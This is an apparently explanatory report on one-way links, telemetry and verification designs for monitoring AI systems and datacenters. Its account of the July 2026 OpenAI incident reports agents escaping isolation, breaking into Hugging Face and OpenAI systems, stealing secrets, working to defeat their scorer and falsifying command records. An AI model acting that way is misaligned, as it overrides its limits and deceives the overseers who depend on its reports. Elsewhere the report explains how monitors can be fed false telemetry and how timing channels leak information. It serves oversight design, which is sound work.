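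The result depends heavily on who counts as a remote attacker. Srinivasan and Vasu let this attacker control any machine on the institution's networks and have the resources of a state. The attacker may not touch the computer, plug anything into it, show anything to its camera or send radio signals to its antenna. Srinivasan and Vasu class anyone who transmits into the broadcast band as a physical attacker, even from far away. A satellite channel therefore fails the third condition by definition.

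That definition does not help with a diode. The machine that feeds the diode is on a network, so an attacker who may control any networked machine may control that one and write to the channel without going near the receiver, which reads what arrives. Keeping the attacker out depends on a separate assumption, that the receiver checks a cryptographic signature on all incoming data and rejects anything unsigned before processing it. Srinivasan and Vasu call this assumption critical and say that malicious input remains possible without it. The direction of the link adds no protection here, since the same check would reject forged data on a two-way connection.

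Some code also has to receive and unpack a packet before checking its signature, and a packet like Witty's could exploit a flaw in that code. Srinivasan and Vasu exclude software flaws from their proof.

They also argue that a network worm cannot infect a computer with no network interface, because the computer is not part of the network the worm travels through. That is sound for a computer with no interface, but in their diode version the computer has a port that receives data. They describe a worm as spreading to machines that process network input, as this computer does at that port. Slammer, a 2003 worm they list among those their design defeats, spread in single packets that needed no reply. Whether such a packet infected the receiver would depend on what the diode's sending side forwarded and what software the receiver ran.

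The larger difficulty for an outside monitor of an AI system is that the sender is the party under suspicion. A valid signature on a log record proves that the collector sent the record and that nobody has changed it since, but it also covers any text the AI wrote in that record. An overseer cannot cite the theorem as evidence that such a monitor is safe, because all three conditions hold: the AI can write to the channel, the monitor reads it, and nobody has to visit the monitor or transmit by radio.

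Their conclusion that the receiver cannot join a botnet (a group of hijacked machines under an attacker's control) only partly applies to an AI monitor. A corrupted monitor with no route out cannot report back or request instructions. But an AI that still controls some of the telemetry could keep sending the monitor instructions, without knowing whether they worked.

### The July 2026 attacks at OpenAI

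An AI system may attempt an attack even when it is not taking a hacking test. In May 2026, according to OpenAI, an agent in training tried to exploit an internal server to reach the internet. Its task was to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open.

In July a much larger group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and then into OpenAI's own systems. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI ran them in isolated environments without direct internet access, but let them fetch software packages from a shared internal server. The agents used this server as a message board and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

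OpenAI invited outside investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's servers were in a position much like a monitor's because they processed files from strangers. In OpenAI's account, an agent first uploaded a dataset that made a server return its own credentials in the dataset's preview. Later that day, another crafted file made a server run a command. Agents then installed a small program that fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results.

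If those servers had received files only through a diode and had no other connections, the agents would have gained nothing from the first file, because the credentials came back in a reply. The installed program could not have fetched commands. The file that made a server run a command could still have worked, but the agents would have had to design it without seeing how the server responded to earlier attempts.

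The agents also tried hard to learn how the test was scored. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and it led them to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented this check, yet the agents spent days trying to defeat it, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. Because the rules were hidden, the agents wasted much of their work, but they also had a reason to break into places where they thought the rules might be.

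On 19 July, agents in one evaluation run used a known operating system flaw to escape their isolated environment and reach the machine running it. In a separate run, agents regained administrator access to the package server using key material that earlier agents had left behind. That day agents also took control of a computing cluster, read 956 stored secrets and replaced parts of a running evaluation with versions they controlled.

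The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. If a sensor also receives settings from the monitor, an intruder with its credentials might be able to see or change what the monitor looks for. Over a one-way reporting link, the intruder could have sent false readings, but could not have read the detection rules or logged in to the monitor.

A one-way reporting link would not have stopped any of the intrusions. The agents moved through the package server, the operating system and cloud services, and a diode on the telemetry link would not have blocked any of those routes. OpenAI says that denying the agents direct internet access was not enough because they could reach shared services with their own connections. It is now restricting those indirect routes and putting independent network controls around its research computers.

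The link also would not have made the telemetry accurate. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification, in which an agent had run a different command from the one shown, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, when agents were scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that it did not need to stop. On 19 July the first alarm came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. A diode could have protected the monitor that raised these alarms, but it would not have changed how people responded to them.

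In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, says he found it more worrying that the agents had also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking. This suggests that an overseer should closely monitor other tests too. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs. It estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

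## Choosing what to measure and where to tap it

The written reasoning that OpenAI now monitors comes from the agents themselves. A one-way link would carry it out of the site intact whether it was true or false, so the accuracy of the telemetry depends on what produced the record.

An overseer can rank possible telemetry by how far the monitored system can make the record differ from what happened. An AI agent influences every measurement of its actions because it chooses those actions. If it writes its own report, it can also describe an action it never took, but it can't make a power meter show a busy processor without keeping the processor busy.

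The table lists sources from easiest to hardest to falsify, assuming that the AI system is the suspect and the company running it is honest.

| Telemetry | How the AI system could falsify it | What it reveals | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own explanations | Write something untrue | Stated plans and reasons | Whatever the system leaves out | Reading and judging the text |
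| Logs written on its host | Gain administrator access, then edit them | Commands, files and programs in detail | Events after an intruder disables logging | Little, as most hosts already keep logs |
| Records kept by services it calls | Take over a service or steal its signing key | Requests and their outcomes | Actions that involve no participating service | Persuading services to take part |
| Memory read from outside the host | Rearrange memory so that the monitor misreads it | Running programs, including hidden ones | Encrypted memory, and changes between readings | Specialised software, and slower operation if it reads often |
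| Copied network traffic | Disguise data before sending it | Every byte on the tapped cable | Activity inside the machine, and other routes out | Taps, storage and analysis |
| Power use | Do extra or wasteful work | Roughly how hard the processors work | What the work is for | Cheap meters, but difficult analysis |

### Explanations, logs and receipts

When a coding agent installs a software package nobody asked for, its own explanation may be the only record of why. Such explanations are therefore worth collecting, but only as leads to check against other records.

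The host's log would show the installation command, the time and the files that changed. An agent with ordinary permissions cannot alter this log, but one that gains administrator access can edit old entries and forge new ones. Sending each entry out immediately limits the damage, because the agent cannot recall or delete a record that has crossed a one-way link. If the collector instead sends a batch every minute, the agent can still alter up to a minute's worth of entries before they are sent.

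The services an agent calls can keep a record that neither the agent nor its operator controls. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol for this called Sello. With each request, the agent presents an authorisation token that contains the public encryption key of its owner, the person or organisation it acts for. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and adds it to a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The owner later searches the log for the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

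In the example, the package registry would sign a receipt for the download. The agent could lie about the download and erase the host's log, but it could not forge the registry's signature. Receipts take little processor time. On a laptop, Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 to verify one. Each receipt occupies 467 bytes, so 100,000 of them would fill about 47 megabytes.

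Receipts have large gaps, however. An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, so the owner cannot distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. A service that colludes with the operator can sign false receipts. The log's operator can return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten will pass every check. To counter such omissions, Figuera suggests sending receipts to several independent logs or downloading a whole log to search it locally. The owner also can't read what the agent sent from the hashes, and so needs another copy of the data. The biggest obstacle is adoption. Services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera reports that none did in 2026.

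A monitor isolated behind a diode cannot query a public log, so a separate machine would have to fetch the receipts and pass them to the monitor, perhaps through a second diode.

### Reading memory from outside the host

Moving a monitor away from the system it watches protects the monitor but gives it a poorer view. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes this trade-off. An intruder can *evade* a monitor by disguising an activity, or *attack* it by tampering with the monitor itself. A monitor on the host is hard to evade because it has a detailed view, but an intruder who takes over the host can blind it or make it send false reports. A monitor on the network is harder to attack, but it has to infer from traffic what is happening inside the machine.

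Garfinkel and Rosenblum ran the monitored operating system in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. The program that creates the virtual machine, called a *hypervisor*, controls the real hardware and can read all of the virtual machine's memory. The monitor runs outside the virtual machine and reads that memory through the hypervisor. Even an intruder with full control inside the virtual machine cannot alter the monitor without finding a flaw that gives access to the outside. Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected hypervisors to have fewer such flaws than operating systems because hypervisors could be much simpler. Two research hypervisors had only about 30,000 lines of code.

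Livewire, a prototype, was tested against publicly available attack tools. One check compared the operating system's list of running programs with the programs actually in memory. It worked especially well against rootkits, malware that hides an intruder's programs. Another check blocked attempts to modify the core of the operating system. A scanner that searched memory for known malicious text sometimes found an attack tool while it was still downloading, but overly general search terms caused false alarms.

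To interpret raw memory, the monitor needs a description of how the operating system arranges it. An intruder can exploit this by switching the system to a new copy of an important table while the monitor keeps checking the old one. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore treat everything read from the host as "tainted", since it may mislead the monitor or even harm it. For example, a list that loops back on itself could keep the monitor reading forever.

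Checks that waited for a particular event caused no measurable slowdown until that event occurred. Checks at regular intervals slowed the system more as the intervals shortened. Over a one-way link, the overseer has to set the schedule in advance.

Modern AI systems also make memory monitoring harder in two ways. Much of a model's computation happens on specialised AI chips, whose memory Livewire did not read. Cloud companies also offer virtual machines with encrypted memory, to protect customers' privacy from whoever runs the hypervisor. As Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the hypervisor can then read only encrypted data. An operator that adopts this protection therefore also prevents a memory monitor from reading the unencrypted data.

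### Copying traffic and measuring power

The simplest tap for an optical fibre is a passive splitter, a piece of glass that sends part of the light down a second fibre. It has no processor or software for an intruder to attack. But light injected into the second fibre can travel back towards the first, so the designer has to add an optical isolator or use a receiver with no laser to make the branch one-way.

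A tap would show when the coding agent connected to the package registry and how much data was transferred. Encryption would hide what the agent downloaded unless the monitor had the key. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note the same problem inside datacenters in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*: tapping the traffic between AI chips is useful only if it is unencrypted or someone shares the key.

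The cost depends on where the taps go. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates that the upfront cost of taps between a datacenter and the outside world would be less than 0.01% of the datacenter's. The cables between chips carry far more data, and Cankaya expects that taps there would have to be introduced gradually.

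Power meters collect no text or files, so they expose few of the operator's secrets. They would not detect the package installation, but they can help an auditor look for large amounts of undeclared computing. But electricity use is a poor guide to the amount of useful computation. Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip's *utilisation*, the share of its theoretical speed that it achieves, can range from below 1% to around 90%.

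One of their methods counts the hours for which chips were active and asks how many of those hours the declared work explains:

explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose 10,000 chips run for a day, or 240,000 chip-hours, and an honest operator achieves 40% utilisation. An auditor who assumes 50% will calculate that the declared work needed only 192,000 chip-hours, and the remaining fifth will look suspicious. If the auditor assumes 40% and the operator secretly achieves 50%, the operator can hide 48,000 chip-hours of other work every day.

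Much smaller amounts can matter. If each of those 10,000 chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1% of them could reach 10²⁴ operations in under four months. Gloria Z uses 10²⁴ because it is the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed. Natural variation can be as large as that 1%. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that its Llama 3 training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

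An overseer can learn more by comparing sources. If a registry's receipt shows a download that is missing from the host's log, the log is incomplete or someone has altered it. Such comparisons require records to have matching identifiers and timestamps from synchronised clocks before they leave the site.

If the overseer suspects the company rather than the AI, the ranking changes, because the company could falsify host logs, memory readings and its own power meters. The overseer would do better to rely on receipts from independent services and on taps it has installed and can guard.

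### A design for two parties that distrust each other

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a complete system for the harder case, in which the datacenter's operator may be lying. The paper is a working draft, also posted on the forum LessWrong to attract criticism, and nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya imagines rival governments that have agreed, for example, to run only approved AI models and never to use them for fraud or covert influence campaigns. The *operator* owns the datacenter, and the *verifier* represents the other side. Running an approved model for a forbidden purpose is the hardest violation to catch, because only the content of the traffic reveals it.

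The design relies on *commitments*, like the hashes in the treaty scheme by Cankaya and colleagues. Each is perhaps 32 bytes long, and nobody can feasibly find different data that match it, so the operator cannot swap the data once the verifier has the hash. The verifier cannot recover the data from the hash unless the data are easy to guess. If a message contained only a four-digit code, the verifier could hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Long stretches of varied traffic are much harder to guess.

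Commitments also shrink the telemetry. If each hash covers one megabyte, a gigabit link at full speed produces only 125 hashes per second, which total 4,000 bytes. Cankaya has not settled how much traffic each hash should cover.

Suppose a user sends a prompt to a model in the datacenter:

1. The prompt enters an isolated group of AI chips over a monitored fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. A passive splitter copies the light.
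2. A tap hashes the copied traffic in groups of network packets. Its logic is fixed in hardware and never interprets the contents, so it handles the prompt like any other traffic.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier over a fibre that another splitter copies for the operator. Both parties store them and record when they arrived. The tap adds no times of its own, because it could hide information in the last digits.
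4. The operator hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest of which hashes correspond to which files.
5. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random and sends the list through a diode to an *auditing environment*, a small isolated group of computers inside the datacenter.
6. The operator gives the auditing environment the traffic behind those hashes and the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the model's weights and software versions.
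7. At least three computers examine the evidence separately. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each computer confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, repeats the calculation, compares the answers and checks whether the use complied with the agreement.
8. If the computers agree, a short result leaves over a fibre that both parties can read. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that passed.

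If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the audit. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied or the equipment may have a fault, so the parties investigate. If the three computers disagree, no result leaves and the parties also investigate. A malicious computer could disagree on purpose to pass the verifier one bit of information, so the parties need to agree in advance how many disagreements to tolerate.

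The diode in step 5 points into the site, the opposite way from a telemetry diode. The verifier sends challenges through it to choose what to audit, and the auditing environment, which holds the operator's secrets, cannot reply over the same fibre. The operator can check this by attaching splitters and looking for light travelling out of the site. The challenges are an inbound control channel, but that channel ends at the auditing computers, not the AI chips.

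### Why each party could accept the design

The operator has to let devices it distrusts handle its secrets inside its own building. Cankaya responds that the underlying data never leave the site, even encrypted, and that the operator can read everything those devices send. A malicious tap might still hide information in the timing or other physical properties of the light carrying its signal, so the operator's own equipment receives the signal and retransmits it using newly generated light.

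This equipment could alter the hashes, so a splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's device for comparison. The verifier also receives the hashes before the operator learns which ones it must explain. To cheat safely, the operator would have to prepare a false explanation for every suspicious record, and each would have to hold up when the calculation is repeated.

Repeating the calculation requires fast AI chips, which the verifier may not trust either. A simple device that the verifier does trust gives the chips the original prompt but withholds the recorded answer. A rigged chip cannot fake a match without access to that answer.

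Both parties have to trust the optical parts, which they can examine under a microscope or take to a laboratory. Cankaya advises against trying to build a processor that both would trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing its *doping*, the impurities that determine its electrical behaviour, without adding any circuits. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

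The system can deter a government without stopping every violation, as long as the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A government that breaks the agreement repeatedly has to escape detection every time.

### How many records to check

If a fraction p of the records contain a violation, a randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent choices are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one violation is:

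1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the violation rate is 1%, the chance that 300 checks catch at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and the verifier needs 3,000 checks to reach 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p checks, where p is the violation rate.

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a larger datacenter with the same violation rate needs no more checks. But a fixed number of violations becomes harder to find as the total grows. If 1,000 out of a million daily requests are forbidden, the rate is 0.1%, and 3,000 checks will probably catch one. If the same 1,000 are spread among a billion requests, 3,000 checks have only a 0.3% chance of catching one, and the verifier would need about three million for the same odds as before. Sampling can catch a large forbidden service, but it will probably miss a single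 request for help with a weapon.

The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If a check recognises one with probability d, the chance of catching at least one violation becomes 1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ. With d at one half and a violation rate of 0.1%, 3,000 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one.

If faults make one in 1,000 honest records fail a check, 3,000 checks of an honest operator will produce three false alarms on average. Such false alarms could let a dishonest operator dismiss a real detection as another malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical faults beforehand and to agree on a procedure for investigating failures.

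Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the auditing environment. They let an operator prove that a calculation produced a given result without revealing its private inputs. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed, 28 such chips could produce 3,000 proofs a day. Proofs for the largest models would take more computation, so Cankaya keeps the proofs as a fallback until the methods improve.

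### What remains unsolved

The design covers only datacenters the verifier knows about, and only traffic that passes through the taps. An operator could run forbidden work at a secret site, or send results out by radio. Cankaya therefore relies on guards, inspections and shielding as well as taps.

An auditor may find it hard to account for all the traffic on a datacenter's connection, which carries file transfers and administrators' sessions as well as prompts and answers. Cankaya asks readers how much of it an auditor could realistically reproduce. Even a model's answers can vary slightly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Cankaya argues that an auditor can reproduce an answer exactly with a record of the chip type, the model weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips and how many requests were processed together.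 So far Cankaya has demonstrated this for a small model with about four billion parameters.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design that measures how well a permitted calculation predicts each part of the output. The better the prediction, the less room the operator has to hide the results of other work. The design allows small differences between the prediction and the output, but the parties must decide how much unexplained output to accept.

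Training is harder to monitor than answering prompts because all the chips in a datacenter can be exchanging enormous amounts of data. The verifier would have to treat the datacenter as one unit or tap its fast internal cables. Engineers are still testing whether passive splitters work at those speeds.

Judging what a model is being used for is also difficult. AI inspectors in the auditing environment could read the prompts and answers, but the text might contain instructions designed to mislead them.

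Cankaya suggests an optional second source of evidence, the *memory challenge*. The verifier fills a machine's free memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces of it within a deadline. An operator who had secretly used the memory for something else would have to fetch those pieces from elsewhere. Fetching them from another server takes one to two microseconds, compared with about 0.2 microseconds or less from local memory. The challenging device has to be on site, since light travels only about 200 metres through fibre in a microsecond. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this method telling two servers' memory apart over a network.

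An auditor who broadly trusts an AI company could use a much simpler version. The company could send hashes of its agents' logs through a diode every minute, and the auditor could later visit and ask to see a random selection of the logs. Comparing these with the hashes would reveal whether they had been changed since, but the auditor would still need independent evidence, such as receipts or copied traffic, to check that the logs were true in the first place.

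### How the design compares with other ways to verify an agreement

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as claimed, that it followed the rules, that known datacenters did nothing else, and that no hidden datacenters exist. They identify six largely independent approaches:

| Approach | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
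| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips sign | The verifier may not trust the manufacturer, and flawed chips are expensive to replace |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips or servers | The most complete taps require redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other physical readings, combined with repeated calculations | Estimates of computation are imprecise |
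| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information from spying | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Cankaya's design combines network taps with the repeated calculations that Baker and colleagues pair with analogue sensors. To establish trust in the equipment, Baker and colleagues suggest devices that both sides vet, while Cankaya gives each side its own processors, which check each other.

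The two works also put the taps in different places. Baker and colleagues would put a tap close to the chips if it had to provide strong evidence by itself, because there it could capture everything the chips exchange. They expect taps further away to serve more as a supplement to repeated calculations. Cankaya accepts the greater distance because taps there are cheaper and easier to install in existing datacenters, so the design depends heavily on repeating the calculations accurately.

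Security features inside the chips would give a more direct view. A chip can sign a statement about the software it has loaded, which an auditor can check remotely. Gloria Z points out that such a statement covers one virtual machine, and the operator could start another, unmonitored one on the same hardware. Power and traffic readings could help reveal the second machine's work. Anyone with access to the manufacturer's keys could also forge the statement.

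None of Cankaya's equipment can find a hidden datacenter. To find one, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, and using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering. The last three need little new technology, and large projects are hard to keep secret. Google's paper on its Gemini models, for example, lists 1,254 contributors. Secrecy will become easier if AI lets companies develop models with fewer people.

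Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the technical approaches until researchers made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gave a somewhat more optimistic assessment, that datacenter verification could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

A simpler system based mainly on power readings might be useful sooner. These readings can help distinguish training a model from running one, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to be more than a supplement. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, would instead base an early-warning system on them, since a warning requires less certainty than proof. Such a system could detect an undeclared training run, but not an approved model running for a forbidden purpose, because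 the chips would draw much the same power as they would for a permitted one.

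## Building the link and trusting data that cannot be acknowledged

After choosing what to measure, an overseer still has to get the data out of the site. Because a one-way link carries no acknowledgements or requests, its builder has to keep losses low and design the data so that the monitor can detect forged, replayed or missing data on its own.

### What has to fail before data can flow back

A designer can enforce one direction with a firewall rule, a program that only sends, or optical hardware.

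| Method | What stops a reply | What has to fail | Who could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | The firewall discards incoming traffic | The rule or the firewall's software | An administrator who makes a mistake, or a remote attacker who finds a flaw |
| Send-only program | The program has no code for reading replies | Any other software on the machine that handles incoming packets | A remote attacker who finds a flaw, or an intruder who starts another program |
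| Optical diode | No fibre leads back to the sender | The wiring | Someone with access to the equipment |

UDP needs no replies, but a machine that sends UDP packets can also receive them, and its operating system has to examine each one before discarding it. A send-only program therefore protects itself but not the rest of the machine. If the AI system gained control of that machine, it could start a second program to listen for replies, and only a firewall could block them.

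Hardware is also easier to inspect. Someone can change a firewall rule for a minute and then restore it, so an inspector who reads the current rules learns little about what they were between visits. Nobody can rewire a diode remotely, and unbroken seals on its box are good evidence that nobody has rewired it by hand since the last visit.

### A diode for $70

A *media converter* is a small box that turns the electrical signals on a network cable into light and back. It has one port that transmits light and one that receives it. Story and den Besten built their diode from two gigabit converters and a fibre splitter, following instructions from the open-source project OSDD. The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

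A fibre runs from the sending converter's transmit port to the splitter, which divides the light between two more fibres. One leads to the receiving converter. The other loops back to the sending converter's receive port, because the automatic negotiation that sets up an Ethernet connection fails without incoming light. No fibre leaves the receiving converter's transmit port, which Story and den Besten covered with electrical tape.

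The loop carries only the sender's own signal, so it is not a return path. An inspector should still trace it by hand, because adding a return path would require the port the loop occupies.

Vendors of commercial diodes do not publish reliability figures, according to Story and den Besten, so a buyer cannot tell whether a higher price means less data loss. A commercial product does come with software and support, and it may have a security certificate that a regulator requires. Ordinary parts are useful when an auditor and an AI company distrust each other, because the two can buy several sets from different shops and choose one at random. This makes it hard for either of them to supply a rigged set.

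### Why packets go missing

Story and den Besten measured how much data their diode lost by repeatedly sending a billion random bits (125 megabytes) through it and comparing hashes of the sent and received data. They ran up to 10,000 transfers for each combination of settings, first between two small Linux computers and then between two Macs. An ordinary cable alongside the diode let them automate the tests, and a simple program they wrote recorded which packets failed to arrive.

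On Linux, 99.99% of the missing packets had crossed the fibre safely, but the receiving computer discarded them because its program read them too slowly. An operating system keeps incoming packets in a buffer until a program reads them, and on Linux this buffer holds 213 kilobytes by default. A gigabit link can fill it in 1.7 milliseconds. If the program pauses for longer, perhaps to write to a disk, the buffer overflows.

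Three changes helped on Linux:

- **Separate reading from writing.** At 500 megabits a second, a program that read packets and wrote out their contents in turn completed only 33% of transfers. When a second thread did the writing, all 10,000 succeeded.
- **Send larger packets.** With the second thread and no speed limit, fewer than 10% of transfers succeeded when each packet carried 1,472 bytes. With 65,507 bytes per packet, 99.95% did, because the program had far fewer packets to handle.
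- **Enlarge the buffer.** An 8.4-megabyte buffer raised the success rate for the small packets from under 10% to 99.99%. It takes 67 milliseconds to fill at full speed.

Enlarging the buffer requires administrator rights on Linux, so Story and den Besten looked for settings that worked without enlarging it. An overseer normally controls the receiving computer and so can enlarge the buffer.

Sending more slowly did not always improve reliability. The program that read and wrote in turn succeeded 99.61% of the time at full speed, three times as often as at 500 megabits a second. On the Macs, the largest packets were sometimes less reliable than smaller ones. Builders therefore have to test the equipment they will use, at the rate they will run it.

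### Repairing losses in advance

The sender can include extra data to replace lost packets. The simplest method is to send everything twice.

A billion bits fill 1,909 packets of the largest size. Suppose each packet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting lost, independently of the others. This is much worse than a well-tuned link but makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The chance that at least one packet is missing is:

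1 − 0.999¹⁹⁰⁹ ≈ 85%

If the sender transmits each packet twice, the receiver lacks a packet only when both copies go missing, which has a probability of 1 in a million. The chance that the transfer fails is then:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁹⁰⁹ ≈ 0.2%

Real losses are not independent, however. On the Macs, the three transfers that failed with the large buffer each lost between 13 and 80 packets in a row. If the sender transmits the two copies of a packet back to back, a burst like that destroys both, so the copies need to be further apart than the longest burst.

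Story and den Besten applied this in *pydiode*, a program they wrote for sending data through diodes. By default it sends a chunk of 100 packets and then repeats the whole chunk. The two copies of each packet are 100 packets apart, so the transfer survives the loss of any 100 consecutive packets. At the end it sends a hash of all the data, which the receiver uses to check whether the transfer succeeded.

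With the largest packets, 100 packets take about 52 milliseconds at full speed. That is long enough to cover a brief pause in the receiving program but not a restart, which might take minutes. A collector can cover longer failures by also repeating its important records an hour later and again the next day. This matters for AI oversight because the records of a short incident are likely to be next to each other in the stream, so one burst of losses could remove them all.

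*Forward error correction* usually needs less extra data than repetition. The sender calculates repair packets from a group of data packets, and the receiver uses them to rebuild missing ones. UDPcast, an older open-source program, can add 32 repair packets to every 128 data packets, so the receiver can recover the data after losing any 32 of the 160. It also interleaves eight such groups, so a burst of 80 lost packets removes about ten from each.

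The table compares four programs on Linux. Netcat is a general-purpose networking tool, and lidi comes from France's national cybersecurity agency.

| Program | Protection against loss | Success with little or no protection | Fastest setting with no failures | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | None | — |
| UDPcast | Error correction and a speed limit | 77–83% without error correction | 32 repair packets per 128, at 750 megabits a second | 3.98 s |
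| lidi | Error correction | 99.29% with the default 2% repair data | 50% repair data | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | Repetition and a speed limit | 99.62% with one copy at full speed | Two copies at full speed | 2.35 s |

A receiver needs to be fast even with error correction, because calculating the missing packets takes time and a program that falls behind while doing it loses more packets. Story and den Besten's simple program had no error correction, but with a second thread and a speed limit it completed every transfer, taking 2.45 seconds on average. They advise developers to reduce losses first and then repair the rest.

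Speed may matter less to an overseer than the amount of code that handles data from the AI system, since a flaw in that code could let a malicious packet take over the monitor. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of Python and needs only the standard library. UDPcast has 7,709 lines of C, a language in which memory errors are common. Lidi has 3,592 lines of Rust, which prevents most such errors, but it relies on another 887,355 lines of third-party code.

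After 10,000 successful transfers in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. A collector that made one such transfer every minute would make 525,600 in a year, and about 160 of them could fail.

Some failures also stop the receiving program. Lidi's receiver never exited after a failed transfer. UDPcast's receiver once waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the first packet. The Macs crashed repeatedly, in one set of tests after 35, 48 and 71 hours of continuous sending. Telemetry has to run for years, so the overseer needs a separate program that detects when the receiver has stopped and restarts it.

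### The NRL Pump and its small return path

Some designers accept a narrow return path so that the sender knows its data arrived. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) proposed a device for sending messages into a classified network, meant to keep secrets from leaking out through the acknowledgements. In AI oversight, the collector would be the sender and the monitor the receiver, and the aim would be to keep the monitor's information from the AI system.

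The Pump sits between them and works as follows:

1. The collector sends a message and waits for an acknowledgement.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer, waits for a random time and sends an acknowledgement of its own.
3. Separately, the Pump passes the message to the monitor and deletes it once the monitor confirms receipt.
4. The Pump averages the monitor's recent response times and adjusts the random delays in step 2 to match.

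If the monitor slows down, the acknowledgements slow down too, so the collector sends less and the buffer rarely fills. The Pump can also recover from a crash if it has permanent storage and the messages are numbered. The collector resends anything the Pump has not acknowledged, and the Pump identifies duplicates by their numbers. An acknowledgement shows only that an intermediate device has the message, as with the proxy in front of a diode, but the Pump keeps trying to deliver the message until the monitor has it too.

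The monitor cannot put words into an acknowledgement, but it can influence when one arrives. Suppose malicious programs at both ends cooperate over an ordinary link. The program at the monitor's end replies after one unit of time to send a 0 and after two units to send a 1. If N(k) is the number of different messages it can send in k units, each message ends in either a 0 or a 1, so:

N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2)

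These are the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The leak is therefore log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per unit of time. Using more than two delays raises the leak, but never above one bit per unit.

The Pump makes it harder to signal through the timing of acknowledgements because its random delays obscure the signal, and a slow reply from the monitor also delays later acknowledgements. Kang and Moskowitz chose an exponential distribution for the delays because it has no maximum. If the delay could never exceed ten seconds, a program could signal without error by waiting eleven seconds.

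They estimated that the Pump leaks at most about 1/n as much as an ordinary link, where n is the number of messages its buffer holds. If an acknowledgement takes at least a millisecond, an ordinary link could leak up to 1,000 bits a second, while a Pump with room for 1,000 messages would leak at most one bit a second.

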